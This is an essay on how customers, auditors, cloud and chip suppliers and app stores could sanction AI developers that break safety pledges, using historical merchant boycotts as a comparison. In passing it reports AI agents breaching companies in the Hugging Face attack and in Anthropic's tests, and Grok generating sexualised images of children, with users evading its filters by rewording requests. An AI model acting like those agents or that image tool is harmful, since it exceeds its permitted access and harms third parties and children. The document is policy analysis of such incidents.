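Flemish merchants had rules for embargo-breakers as early as 1240. A man of Ypres or Douai who defied the guild's decisions could no longer sell, lodge or eat with the other guild members, and anyone who ignored this ostracism had to pay 5 shillings. The fine dealt with a second kind of free riding, since shunning a disloyal member is also a nuisance that each merchant would rather leave to the others.

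*Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) showed that self-interested people can cooperate even when they keep changing partners, because others sanction anyone who wrongs one of them. A community can extend this norm to the punishers by making it an offence not to punish. A customer that kept buying from a sanctioned developer would then lose its own good standing, and so would a member that went on dealing with that customer. The same rule applies at every step, so the community doesn't need a new one each time. But good standing has to be worth more than the cost of refusing. In the example of the 1,000 customers, each would need to have at least $1.9 million at stake.

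Kandori also found an example in which a community could cooperate even though each member knew only their own experience. One betrayal can then cause cooperation to break down across the community. That would be a poor way to discipline AI developers, because customers would end up punishing the ones that had kept their pledges.

AI customers seem to have little they could withhold from one another to enforce a boycott. Maghribi traders worked as each other's agents, and guild merchants shared a monopoly, but a hospital and a carmaker that use the same model may have no other connection. They would have to create a shared benefit that members would lose by breaking the boycott.

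### Clauses, thresholds and bonds

Businesses could do some of this by contract. The simplest device is a clause that ends a purchase when an auditor finds a breach. It might work as follows:

1. The contract identifies the pledge, including its version and date, and names the auditor.
2. If the auditor reports a breach, the developer has a fixed time, say 30 days, to repair it.
3. If the auditor does not confirm the repair in time, the contract ends and the customer pays no penalty for leaving.

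The customer commits before any breach, while the developer is still competing for its business. It also has time to prepare a second supplier, which lowers k. The clause should end the contract automatically, because a customer that only has the right to leave will still be tempted to stay. Even then, the developer could offer a discount in return for a new contract without the clause, much as Bruges courted Cologne. Customers could guard against this by each promising to pay the others if it accepts such an offer.

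A threshold pledge addresses the fear of acting alone. Each customer promises to stop buying after a breach, but the promise takes effect only when enough customers have signed (500 in the example), so a business that signs early risks nothing if the campaign fails. If exactly 500 have signed, each knows the sanction will collapse if it keeps buying, so p rises from 1% to 100%. Leaving is then worth $10 million to each business and still costs $2 million.

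However, the 500 customers that don't sign get the same benefit without having to stop buying. Everyone would prefer to be one of them, so the campaign may stall at 300 signatures. A signatory might also keep buying in secret after the promise takes effect.

A bond helps here. Milgrom, North and Weingast showed that reputation can serve as one, even in a group where any two members rarely meet. Where reputation is too weak, each member can deposit money with an independent holder and lose it if they keep buying after the trigger, the event after which members are supposed to act. For the 1,000 customers, a deposit of a little over $1.9 million would be enough. Members would still need a way to find out who had kept buying.

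A developer could also post a bond of its own and forfeit it on breach, which would spare customers from having to give up a model. The bond must be large enough to allow for breaches that nobody discovers. If breaking a pledge would save the developer $100 million and the auditor would catch half of all breaches, the bond has to exceed $200 million. The money should not go to the accuser, because customers would then have the same reason to accuse an honest developer that merchants had in Harbord's model.

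A developer might accept a bond to win customers' trust, provided that they cared enough about its pledges to give it more business. Greif noticed that medieval rulers often helped foreign merchants to organise, allowing them to hold assemblies and elect consuls. He argues that merchants trusted a ruler more if they could punish him, so more of them came to trade.

### Who could pull the trigger?

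In 1261, Flemish merchants from five cities agreed to boycott any seller of English wool who cheated one of them and refused to make amends. Each city appointed one man to judge complaints and to persuade wrongdoers to put things right. Without such a judge, members of a coalition may disagree about whether a breach has occurred, and anyone who wants to keep trading can say he wasn't convinced.

For AI, the obvious candidate is an independent auditor. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed giving outside experts secure access to a developer's confidential information so they could check the company's claims and compare its practices with its own stated policies. This is close to what a sanctioning coalition would need.

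The proposal grades audits by how much confidence they give. At the first of four levels, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. The second level, which Brundage and colleagues recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, requires more access to confidential information and covers the whole company. Only at the fourth level could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company, and they considered the top two levels not yet feasible. For now, an auditor might miss a breach that a developer was determined to hide.

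Other parts of the proposal would work well in a trigger for sanctions. Companies would have a chance to correct factual errors before publication. Auditors would carry out new reviews after major releases or serious incidents. Their findings would lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer held, so a customer could not rely for a year on a clean report about a model the developer had since replaced.

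METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has already done something similar at Anthropic. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the company's August account of the danger from AI that speeds up AI research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

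A finding that a developer has "plausibly" crossed a threshold may be accurate, but it is hard to use as a trigger for sanctions. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic estimated in its public report that its research had sped up by less than a factor of 2, but allowed in the private version that the factor might be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. A contract that ended when an auditor was "satisfied" that the developer had passed 2 would probably have continued, while one that required only a "reasonable possibility" might have ended. Even a developer that had crossed a warning threshold would be in breach only if it then failed to do what it had promised.

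METR published its review on 5 November, almost four months after the date its finding applied to. Anthropic could redact confidential information, although METR could disclose whether the redactions affected its conclusions. In a companion report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. That may well be a good reason, but it means customers have to trust METR for much of the result.

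An auditor also needs to be able to publish bad news. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic redacted nothing, but a coalition could hardly rely on an audit to trigger sanctions if the developer could block its publication. The company has since given a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially.

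Cotra (2026), who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, raised a more basic objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She argued that companies' claims about loss of control are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly. She wanted outside investigators to produce and publish more evidence instead, so that other scientists could judge both the companies and the investigators.

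She is probably right about overall levels of risk, but many pledges are narrower. An auditor can check whether a company ran a test it had promised, or whether a safety report includes the risk tiers that OpenAI had committed to assigning. A coalition would do better to start with these promises and leave broad judgements about safety to a separate process.

Another difficulty with using audits as triggers is that developers give auditors access voluntarily, and will be less willing to do so if they could lose their customers over the result. The coalition would therefore have to treat a refusal to admit an auditor or renew an audit as a reason to act. Otherwise it would punish only the companies that let auditors in.

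### Repair and readmission

A sanction also needs an end, because a developer that can never win its customers back has no reason to repair the damage. Maghribi agents likewise had no reason to pay compensation if merchants would never forgive them. Members also lose out by refusing to deal with the developer for as long as the sanction lasts, and its offers become more tempting over time. If the auditor has made a mistake, a permanent sanction leaves no way to correct it.

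A temporary sanction can still deter cheating. The city in the earlier illustration could save at most 9 by cheating every merchant. It would lose about 9.3 in profit during a complete four-year embargo, so it would do better to stay honest even though it knew the merchants would return.

But lifting an embargo in return for a promise is risky. In 1340 the ruler of Tabriz, in Persia, confiscated the goods of many Genoese traders, and Genoa declared an embargo. Four years later the ruler's ambassadors promised compensation and better treatment. Genoa lifted the embargo and its traders flocked back, but they were robbed again and many were killed. When a later ruler invited the Italians to return, he could not give the guarantees they wanted, and they thought it unsafe to trust his word.

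A coalition should therefore say in advance what counts as repair and ask the auditor to confirm it. A developer that skipped a test could run it, publish the result and add any safeguards the result showed were needed. One that released a model too early might have to withdraw it until the safeguards were ready. Customers could then return on a known date, perhaps after the developer had posted a larger bond.

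The end of a sanction is also a good time to clarify the pledge. When Bruges settled with the Hansa in 1360, the two sides wrote out the merchants' privileges in great detail to rule out one-sided interpretations. A similar settlement could have removed the wording that OpenAI called ambiguous in its dispute with the Midas Project.

### The five tests

Any group that might sanction a frontier developer has to pass five tests:

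1. Can it recognise a breach? Its members need a specific pledge, evidence of conduct that contradicts it, and someone whose finding they will accept.
2. Can it hurt the developer? The loss has to outweigh what the developer gained from the breach, and the developer must not be able to replace what the group withholds.
3. Can it bear the cost of refusing? Members need an acceptable alternative, or enough money and patience to manage without one until the developer repairs the breach.
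4. Can it rely on its members to take part? Each must have its own reason to refuse, or something to lose by dealing with the developer anyway.
5. Can it coordinate lawfully? Antitrust law may treat an agreement among separate businesses to shun a developer as an illegal group boycott, even if they want to make AI safer.

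## Could business customers withhold their spending together?

Business customers have leverage over frontier developers because they now provide at least half of the revenue at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and most can leave at short notice. So far they have used that freedom to save money and protect their own data. No large customer is publicly known to have left a developer over a broken safety pledge.

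### What developers would lose

Anthropic depends on business customers more than OpenAI does. Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026), citing the company's stock-market prospectus, reports that Anthropic brought in $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026. Roughly 80% of that came from businesses that pay by usage. According to the Chinese financial news report *OpenAI三季度营收环比增近50%至100亿美元 企业业务单季翻倍* (东方财富网, 2026), OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in November 2026 that business and consumer customers each bring in half of its revenue.

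The market is large and new. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) put business spending on AI deployment at $177 billion, more than four times the entire market a year earlier. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic. Only part of the spending reaches frontier developers.

A coalition would not need to recruit every customer. *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026) notes that two unnamed customers each provided 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. In the first nine months of 2026, no customer provided more than 10%, but the five largest still accounted for about a quarter. *Anthropic*, by the research firm Sacra, adds that about 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 in the year to September. They brought in 74% of revenue, an average of about $2.2 million each, and about 40 million smaller customers brought in the rest.

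Growth makes it harder to hurt a developer this way. If customers responsible for a tenth of those large accounts' spending left, Anthropic would lose 7.4% of its revenue. But its revenue grew by about 47% between the second and third quarters of 2026, and at that pace it would replace the loss in two and a half weeks.

The loss could still exceed what a developer gained from a breach. Anthropic earned about $5.7 billion a month in the third quarter. If it skipped a promised test to release a model early, and the early release raised one month's revenue by a tenth, it would gain about $570 million. The departing customers would withhold about $420 million a month, which would cancel out that gain in about six weeks. These sums are illustrative and ignore costs, but they far exceed the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation under California's law.

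Customers will also matter more as growth slows. Anthropic's revenue had risen by 144% in the previous quarter, but business AI spending tracked by Ramp, which issues corporate cards, rose by only 1.65% in October, according to *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026). Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion on computing and leases, with nearly $70 billion due in the year from 30 September. It must pay much of this even if its customers use little. But it also had about $147 billion in cash, investments and available credit, so a boycott of a few months would hurt it without threatening its survival.

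### How easily customers can leave

Kahn reported that many of Anthropic's contracts let customers cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. Businesses often buy from both Anthropic and OpenAI, and Sacra describes them moving work between the two as new releases change which model does a job best. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), Michael Levine, finance chief of the cryptocurrency company Fireblocks, explained that nobody could make a three- or five-year bet when a competitor might leap ahead with its next model.

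Leaving a developer may therefore cost a business much less than the $2 million in the earlier example of 1,000 customers. A company that already runs two developers' models has done most of the work of switching, unless it has built a product around one of those models.

Anthropic has been trying to lock in its customers by offering lower rates to businesses that sign multi-year contracts that they can't cancel and that set a minimum spend. By the end of September it had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, up from $10.8 billion three months earlier, although the total is less than it earned in a single quarter. *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*, from the research firm Forrester, urges buyers to resist long contracts. Buyers who want to be able to punish a broken safety pledge should also resist them, or insist on a clause that ends the contract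 if a pledge is broken.

Easy switching has drawbacks for a coalition. A developer that loses customers every week for ordinary reasons won't know that some of them left over a broken pledge unless they tell it. Customers that can leave within a week can also return that quickly once the developer offers a discount.

### What customers have punished

Price is the most common complaint. Kelly (2026), in *‘AI’s price tag is starting to shape its path through the enterprise’*, reported in October that 89% of organisations in a Cloudera survey had scaled back or redesigned their AI plans in 2026 because of the cost of tokens, the units of text by which developers charge. Cloudera sells data and AI software to the same businesses, so it is not a neutral source, and redesigning a plan can be much milder than abandoning it. But spending records are consistent with the survey. Kharazian (2026), in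 *AI spend is being pulled in two different directions*, found that cheaper models were reducing what Ramp's customers spent on AI.

Businesses also react when a developer competes with them. Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its model spending from Anthropic to OpenAI after Anthropic released a rival legal product.

The closest thing to a business boycott concerned data. In June 2026 Anthropic began keeping 30 days of logs of customers' use of its Fable model to spot what it called "complex and novel attacks". In September several large companies were restricting their use of Anthropic's models, as The Information first reported in *Anthropic Data Fears Prompt Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen to Restrict Model Use*. They feared that Anthropic could learn from their intellectual property.

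Business customers worried about their data responded in different ways, according to Reuters' *Palantir, Nvidia curb AI model use over data fears, The Information reports* (2026). Before offering Anthropic's models through its own software, Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments and companies, wanted an irrevocable guarantee that Anthropic would keep no data. Nvidia limited Anthropic's models to less sensitive tasks and relied on its own Nemotron models for internal work. The consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton barred staff from using Anthropic's commercial model for proprietary cybersecurity work. Anthropic and OpenAI say they do not train on business customers' data unless the customer agrees.

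These companies show that large buyers can identify conduct they dislike, cut back within about three months and say what would bring them back. They don't seem to have needed an agreement to do this. Each had its own secrets to protect, so each had reason to act regardless of the others.

The episode is discouraging, though, for anyone hoping that buyers will enforce safety pledges. Anthropic kept the logs to detect misuse, so its customers were punishing it for a safeguard. Without them, it would have had more trouble noticing an attacker who spread his work over many sessions. The customers may still have had a fair complaint. *反噬来了，英伟达限制使用 Anthropic 模型*, a commentary on the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻, claims that the new rule overrode agreements in which Anthropic had promised some businesses it would retain nothing. If so, they were punishing Anthropic for breaking a promise to them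 about their own data, not a safety pledge.

### After the Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 gave customers a much better reason to think about safety. Yet in the quarter when the attack became public, OpenAI's revenue rose nearly 50% to $10 billion, and its business revenue doubled. Friar credited coding tools, cybersecurity products and a new office assistant. By late August, OpenAI was winning back business customers from Anthropic, according to Ramp data reported in *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (Kitson, 2026).

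OpenAI might have grown faster without the attack, and some businesses may have left quietly, since companies seldom explain why they change suppliers. But any such losses were small compared with the business its new models attracted.

Customers had some good reasons to stay. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had also breached companies during tests, after it mistakenly gave them access to the internet. A customer that left OpenAI for its main competitor would have moved to a developer with a similar problem. Security specialists interviewed for SC Media UK's *OpenAI-Hugging Face* also tended to see familiar failings in the attack, such as vulnerable software and exposed passwords, which were a reason to tighten controls on AI agents rather than to drop a supplier. Nobody had established that OpenAI had broken a pledge, either. California did not file its suit until November,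 and customers had no auditor's finding to act on in the meantime.

### QuitGPT

Consumers have tried an open boycott. QuitGPT, a youth-led campaign under way by February 2026, asks people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions and delete the app. Caswell (2026), in *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*, found it still active in June and concerned about OpenAI's power and influence. Campaigners also objected to the politics of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. He had given $25 million to MAGA Inc., which raises money to support Donald Trump, and another $25 million to a group that opposes AI regulation. Broken safety pledges were not the campaign's main grievance.

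In June the organisers claimed that 700,000 people had promised to cancel, according to Everything-PR News' *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026). Many of those people may never have paid for ChatGPT. Even if all of them had been paying $20 a month and then cancelled, OpenAI would have lost $14 million a month, about 0.4% of its revenue in the third quarter.

Independent data show a sharp but brief reaction. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that Americans' uninstalls of the ChatGPT app nearly quadrupled in a day at the end of February, when OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon. OpenAI amended the agreement soon afterwards, but some of its employees had also objected, so it is hard to say how much the boycott contributed. By August, ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users.

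A boycott is hard to distinguish from ordinary customer turnover. Nordqvist (2026), in *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear*, described a study of US card payments which found that people who pay for AI services often switch or cancel even without a boycott. Economists had the same trouble with French wine, which Americans boycotted in 2003 because France opposed the invasion of Iraq. Chavis and Leslie (2009), in *Consumer Boycotts*, estimated that weekly sales fell by 26% at the boycott's peak and by 13% over the six months it lasted. Ashenfelter, Ciccarella and Shatz (2007), in *French Wine and the U.S. Boycott of 2003*, found no effect once they allowed for the usual fall in sales after the holidays and a longer-term decline.

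Companies sometimes give in to a boycott without losing many sales, because they fear for their reputation. Sociologist Brayden King's *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008) found that American corporations boycotted between 1990 and 2005 were more likely to concede if the boycott drew heavy press coverage and if their sales or reputation were already declining. By that standard QuitGPT was well timed, because OpenAI was reportedly missing its revenue targets in the spring of 2026 and Anthropic had just overtaken it in business customers. A campaign against a developer with growing sales and a strong reputation would probably do worse.

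King's finding suggests that business buyers should announce that they are withholding their spending. A hospital group that moves its contract takes some revenue from the developer, and if it publicly gives a broken pledge as its reason, it may also worry the developer's other customers.

### How buyers could organise

Large tomato buyers already run something very like a sanctioning coalition. Under the Fair Food Program, which a farmworkers' organisation in Florida set up, companies including McDonald's and Walmart have signed binding agreements on where they buy tomatoes. An independent body inspects the farms for abuses such as forced labour and unpaid wages. If it suspends a farm, the companies stop buying there until the farm has fixed the problems.

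The abuses had not harmed the buyers themselves, but public campaigns against several of them, including a four-year boycott of Taco Bell, gave those companies a reason to join. Campaigners could similarly ask a bank or a retailer to adopt a rule about AI suppliers, which might achieve more than asking individuals to delete an app. But a supermarket can replace one farm's tomatoes with another's much more easily than a business can replace a frontier model.

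Customers of AI developers could build on arrangements they already have. American hospitals buy supplies through group purchasing organisations, which negotiate prices for thousands of members. Universities share a security questionnaire, the Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit, so suppliers answer the same questions for all of them. European banks and insurers pool their audits of cloud companies through the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group.

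No private purchasing body appears to ask whether a developer has kept its published safety pledges. The universities' questionnaire now covers AI, but its questions concern the product and what happens to the university's data. A few more would be enough to start with:

- Which version of your safety framework applied when you released this model?
- Did you run every test that version required, and has an outside auditor confirmed it?
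- Has any auditor, regulator or court found that you broke a pledge in the past two years?
- Will you tell us within 30 days if any of these answers changes?

A false answer would be a misrepresentation to a customer, which is easier to act on than a broken promise to the public. The answers would also spare each buyer from interpreting the developer's framework itself. If the buyers put the answers into a standard contract, a developer that broke its public pledge would also breach thousands of private agreements.

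The best reason to expect buyers to care is that AI agents now work inside their systems. A company that lets a developer's agents edit its code or read its email could be harmed as Hugging Face was. It therefore has a direct interest in the developer's pledges to monitor its agents, test them for deception and keep them contained, and it might leave if the developer broke them, even if no other customer did. The company has little reason of its own to punish a developer for failing to test whether its models can help people make biological weapons, because the victims would be members of the public.

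For that second kind of pledge, buyers need a way to hold one another to the boycott, and a purchasing group could do this by threatening to take away its discount. Suppose a group negotiates 10% off with several developers and expels any member that keeps buying from one under sanction. For a customer that spends $2.2 million a year, the average for Anthropic's large accounts, membership is worth $220,000 a year. That is far less than the earlier example required, where switching cost $2 million and each customer needed at least $1.9 million at stake. But if switching cost $200,000, each customer would need only $100,000 at stake, and the discount would be enough.

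The group would need an acceptable alternative for its members. If OpenAI and Anthropic had both broken pledges, members might turn to an open-weight model, which a customer can run through a supplier of its choice. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released one, Kimi K3, in July 2026, and American companies already offer it with no data retention. The members could then end up rewarding a developer that had promised much less about safety than the ones they were punishing. To avoid that, the group would have to set a minimum safety standard for every developer, including those that had made no pledges.

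## Could cloud, chip and app-store companies cut a developer off?

Suppliers could hurt a frontier developer much faster than its customers could. A developer needs enormous numbers of specialised chips to train and run its models, and it reaches many of its users through Apple's and Google's app stores. Only a handful of companies provide these chips and stores, so a sanctioning coalition might need three or four members instead of hundreds. In early 2026, the US defence secretary threatened to bar military suppliers from dealing with Anthropic. Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) described such a ban as a death sentence for any company that relied on Amazon for cloud storage and Nvidia for chips.

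However, several of these suppliers own shares in the developers, earn billions from them or compete with them. They have rarely used their power in response to a developer's conduct, and when Apple did so in January 2026, it kept its threat private.

### Who supplies the computing power

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power, while Google, Meta and xAI own much of theirs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (AIStockWire, 2026), a market newsletter's tally of signed contracts, lists OpenAI's main suppliers but includes some capacity that buyers may never take. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the minimum payments in Anthropic's amended prospectus.

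| Developer | Main sources of computing power in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Oracle (about $300 billion), Microsoft ($250 billion), Amazon (about $138 billion) |
| Anthropic | Google (at least $121.3 billion), SpaceX (up to $120.5 billion), Amazon (at least $110 billion), Microsoft (at least $44.9 billion) |
| Google | Its own data centres and chips |
| Meta | Its own data centres, plus $65.2 billion of outside capacity |
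| xAI | Colossus 2, a supercomputer that belongs to its parent company, SpaceX |

The figure for OpenAI and Amazon is what remains of Amazon's $248 billion total after subtracting Anthropic's minimum.

A cloud boycott could therefore seriously harm OpenAI and Anthropic but would barely affect Google or xAI. Nvidia has a wider reach, because it makes the chips in many of these data centres, including those that Anthropic rents from SpaceX. But it can't take back chips it has already sold, so it could only refuse new orders.

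Developers are also trying to depend less on any one supplier. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic has built software to spread its work across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. It has also started leasing its own data centres, at a cost of $125.2 billion over five years. If one supplier cut it off, Anthropic could move some of its work elsewhere, though probably not all of it, because computing power is scarce.

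### What a supplier would lose

Google, Amazon and Microsoft sell computing power to Anthropic, own shares in it, buy its models and develop competing ones. According to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares under an agreement signed in March 2026, and Amazon bought about $5 billion under another signed in April. Google has agreed to provide up to $20 billion more, and Amazon up to $15 billion more, if Anthropic meets certain conditions. Google can own at most 14.99% of Anthropic and Amazon at most 12%, unless they waive these limits. Amazon appears to have reached its limit, because converting the rest of its older loans into shares would have taken it above 12%. Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI after that company's restructuring in October 2025.

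OpenAI's suppliers also rely on it for revenue. Close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors). Oracle is even more exposed, because its OpenAI contract makes up about 45% of its total order backlog, which Mark (2026) puts at $664 billion in *Oracle booked $664 billion in future business*. Oracle publicly reassured investors about that contract in November, according to *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise* (Dina, 2026).

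Investors are nervous about these suppliers. On 8 October the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was approaching $50 billion, below the circulating figure of about $70 billion. The two figures differed because of accounting methods, not because OpenAI had lost customers. Even so, *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Oracle's shares fell 6% that day and those of CoreWeave, another cloud company, fell 8%. Other news may have contributed, but a supplier that suspended OpenAI could expect a much larger fall.

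Suppose Amazon suspended Anthropic for three months over a broken pledge:

1. Anthropic owes Amazon at least $110 billion by April 2036. If it pays evenly, that is about $11 billion a year, so Amazon would forgo about $2.8 billion. It would save little in return, because it would already have paid for the data centres.
2. If the suspension took $100 billion off Anthropic's market value, Amazon's 12% stake would lose $12 billion on paper.
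3. Anthropic can end the contract if Amazon seriously breaches it and fails to put things right. If a court decided that Amazon had no right to suspend, Amazon could lose the rest of the $110 billion too.

Anthropic would also lose revenue. In the second quarter of 2026 it took in $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on computing, or about $2.07 of revenue for each dollar of computing. At that rate, the suspension would cost it about $1.9 billion a month, more than four times its loss in the earlier example of departing customers. It would lose less if other suppliers had spare capacity for its work.

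So Amazon could impose a powerful sanction, but it would bear the cost alone while everyone benefited. Google or Microsoft might profit by selling Anthropic replacement computing power. And because Amazon develops its own models, many people would suspect it of trying to weaken a competitor.

### What the contracts allow

Cloud companies normally have an acceptable-use policy that forbids illegal and harmful activity, and their contracts let them suspend customers who violate it. These policies cover what a customer does with the service, so a developer probably would not violate one by skipping a test it had promised the public. It might well violate one if its agents hacked into another company from a rented server.

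No cloud company is publicly known to have the right to suspend a frontier developer for breaking its own safety framework. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic blacked out large parts of the commercial agreements it filed with its prospectus, so such a term could exist without being public. But the conditions Anthropic has disclosed for further funding from Google and Amazon concern revenue and computing capacity, not safety.

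Elon Musk has come closest to announcing such a term. In May 2026 SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI, leased Anthropic its Colossus 1 supercomputer. Musk wrote on X that SpaceX reserved the right to take the computing power back if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Roytburg (2026) wrote in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago* that it was unclear whether the contract contained this right. Willison (2026) presumed in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* that Musk himself would decide what counted as harm, and saw this as a new risk for Anthropic.

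Musk may not need the clause for long, because the agreements' initial periods end in January and March 2027. After that, either company can cancel on 90 days' notice without giving a reason. This gives SpaceX real power over Anthropic, which it could easily abuse. SpaceX could cancel because Anthropic had broken a pledge, because Grok needed the chips, or because Musk had changed his mind about a company he had called "evil" three months before the lease. Other developers would learn little about the consequences of breaking a pledge unless SpaceX named the pledge and produced evidence.

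Suppliers could use a milder penalty, such as charging more for credit. Broadcom, which leases chips to Anthropic, has agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes (promises to pay later) in place of rent. A note normally carries 9% interest, but one issued during a "Breach Period" carries 13%. This refers to breaches of the contract, not of safety pledges, but a supplier could write a similar clause that raised the rate after an auditor found a broken pledge. On $10 billion of new notes, the extra four percentage points would cost the developer $400 million a year. The supplier would have a reason to enforce the penalty because it would collect more money instead of losing it.

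### Cloud companies as regulatory intermediaries

Governments could also require cloud companies to act. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Lennart Heim and colleagues, proposed that cloud companies serve as intermediaries between regulators and AI developers, much as banks help governments detect money laundering. The cloud companies would protect models from theft, keep records of large customers, verify their activities and take action against any that broke the rules.

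A cloud company can measure how much computing power a customer uses. It can often also tell from the pattern of activity, without reading the customer's data, whether the customer is training a large model or running a finished one. This would help check a promise to pause, such as OpenAI's, because OpenAI's suppliers could see whether its training had stopped. They would struggle, however, to tell which model a given run was for.

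They could learn far less about most other pledges. Records of computing power don't show whether a developer tested its model for deception or added the safeguards it had promised. A developer could also split its training among several clouds, so that no supplier saw all of it, or move it to its own data centres. Regulators would therefore need to combine records from different companies, and probably from different countries.

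A law requiring every cloud company to suspend a developer after a regulator's finding would secure participation much more reliably than a voluntary boycott, because Amazon would not have to fear losing the business to Google. But the cloud companies would be enforcing the law on the government's behalf, and they would have no duty to punish a broken voluntary pledge unless the law covered it.

### Grok and the undressed photographs

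The best recent test of suppliers came from xAI's chatbot, Grok. In late 2025, users of the social network X discovered that Grok would undress people in photographs, including children, if asked. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sampled 20,000 of the images that Grok made between 29 December and 8 January and found 101 sexualised images of children. It estimated that Grok had made about 23,000 such images over the 11 days, or one every 41 seconds, according to The Verge's *Payment processors were against CSAM until Grok started making it*. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) treats 23,000 as a minimum, but the figure is a projection from the sample.

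xAI did not switch the tool off. It first restricted image generation on X to paying users. Lawfare contrasted this with Google's response when its Gemini model produced pictures of Black and Asian Nazis, which were embarrassing but perfectly legal. Google disabled Gemini's image generation until it had fixed the problem.

Senators Ron Wyden, Edward Markey and Ben Ray Luján asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores. *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*, from Senator Wyden's office, points out that the two companies had quickly removed apps for reporting immigration enforcement after pressure from the Department of Homeland Security. The companies left X and Grok up and said nothing in public.

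Apple had been pressing xAI privately. It told the senators on 30 January that it had found both apps in violation of its guidelines and demanded a plan to moderate their content. The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* reports that Apple rejected the first update because the changes "didn't go far enough". Apple then decided that X had largely fixed its problems but that Grok had not, and warned that it could remove Grok from the store. It approved a later version. The public learned of this only when NBC News obtained the letter. Google's reply to the senators has never become public, according to iDrop News' *The Grok-Apple Standoff*.

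Payment companies had a more direct connection to the scandal once xAI began charging for the tool, but none is known to have cut off X or xAI. In August 2025, a group of state attorneys general had already demanded that Visa, Mastercard and others explain how their services were helping to fund deepfake pornography, according to the South Carolina Attorney General's *Attorney General Alan Wilson demands payment platforms stop enabling predators* (2025). When shareholders raised the issue, Visa told them that its existing ban on illegal activity was enough, Payment Expert (2026) reported.

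Payment companies had been much tougher on Civitai, a site where people share AI models for making images. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reports that these companies pressured the site into banning several kinds of sexual content, much of it probably legal.

Outside hosts had less to withhold because xAI had built its own supercomputers to train Grok. National authorities could still act, and some did so quickly. Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to block Grok, according to a 12 January report, *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (Ng and Tarigan, 2026). The Philippines followed on 16 January and lifted its ban five days later, according to ContentAsia. Malaysia restored access after nearly two weeks and Indonesia at the start of February, once X had described its new safeguards (The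 Jakarta Post, 2026).

European regulators took longer. Ofcom (2026), Britain's online safety regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. Three days later X said it had stopped the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. Ofcom welcomed the change but continued its investigation, which was still open in October. Ofcom could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the separate Grok service, because British law did not cover it, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*. The European Commission's investigation was also unfinished in early December, when an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect. Vergnolle found that X had published three annual reports on the risks of its service, none of which assessed Grok.

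All this pressure had some effect. In January xAI limited the editing of pictures of real people and blocked image generation in certain countries. Apple probably deserves some of the credit, but its threat coincided with the national bans and Ofcom's investigation, so nobody can say how much. But NBC News found that users could still get around some of the restrictions by rewording their requests. In June, *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reported that explicit images were still on the platform. The countries that restored Grok had relied heavily on xAI's assurances, as Genoa had relied on Tabriz's when it lifted its embargo.

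### Why Amazon removed Parler

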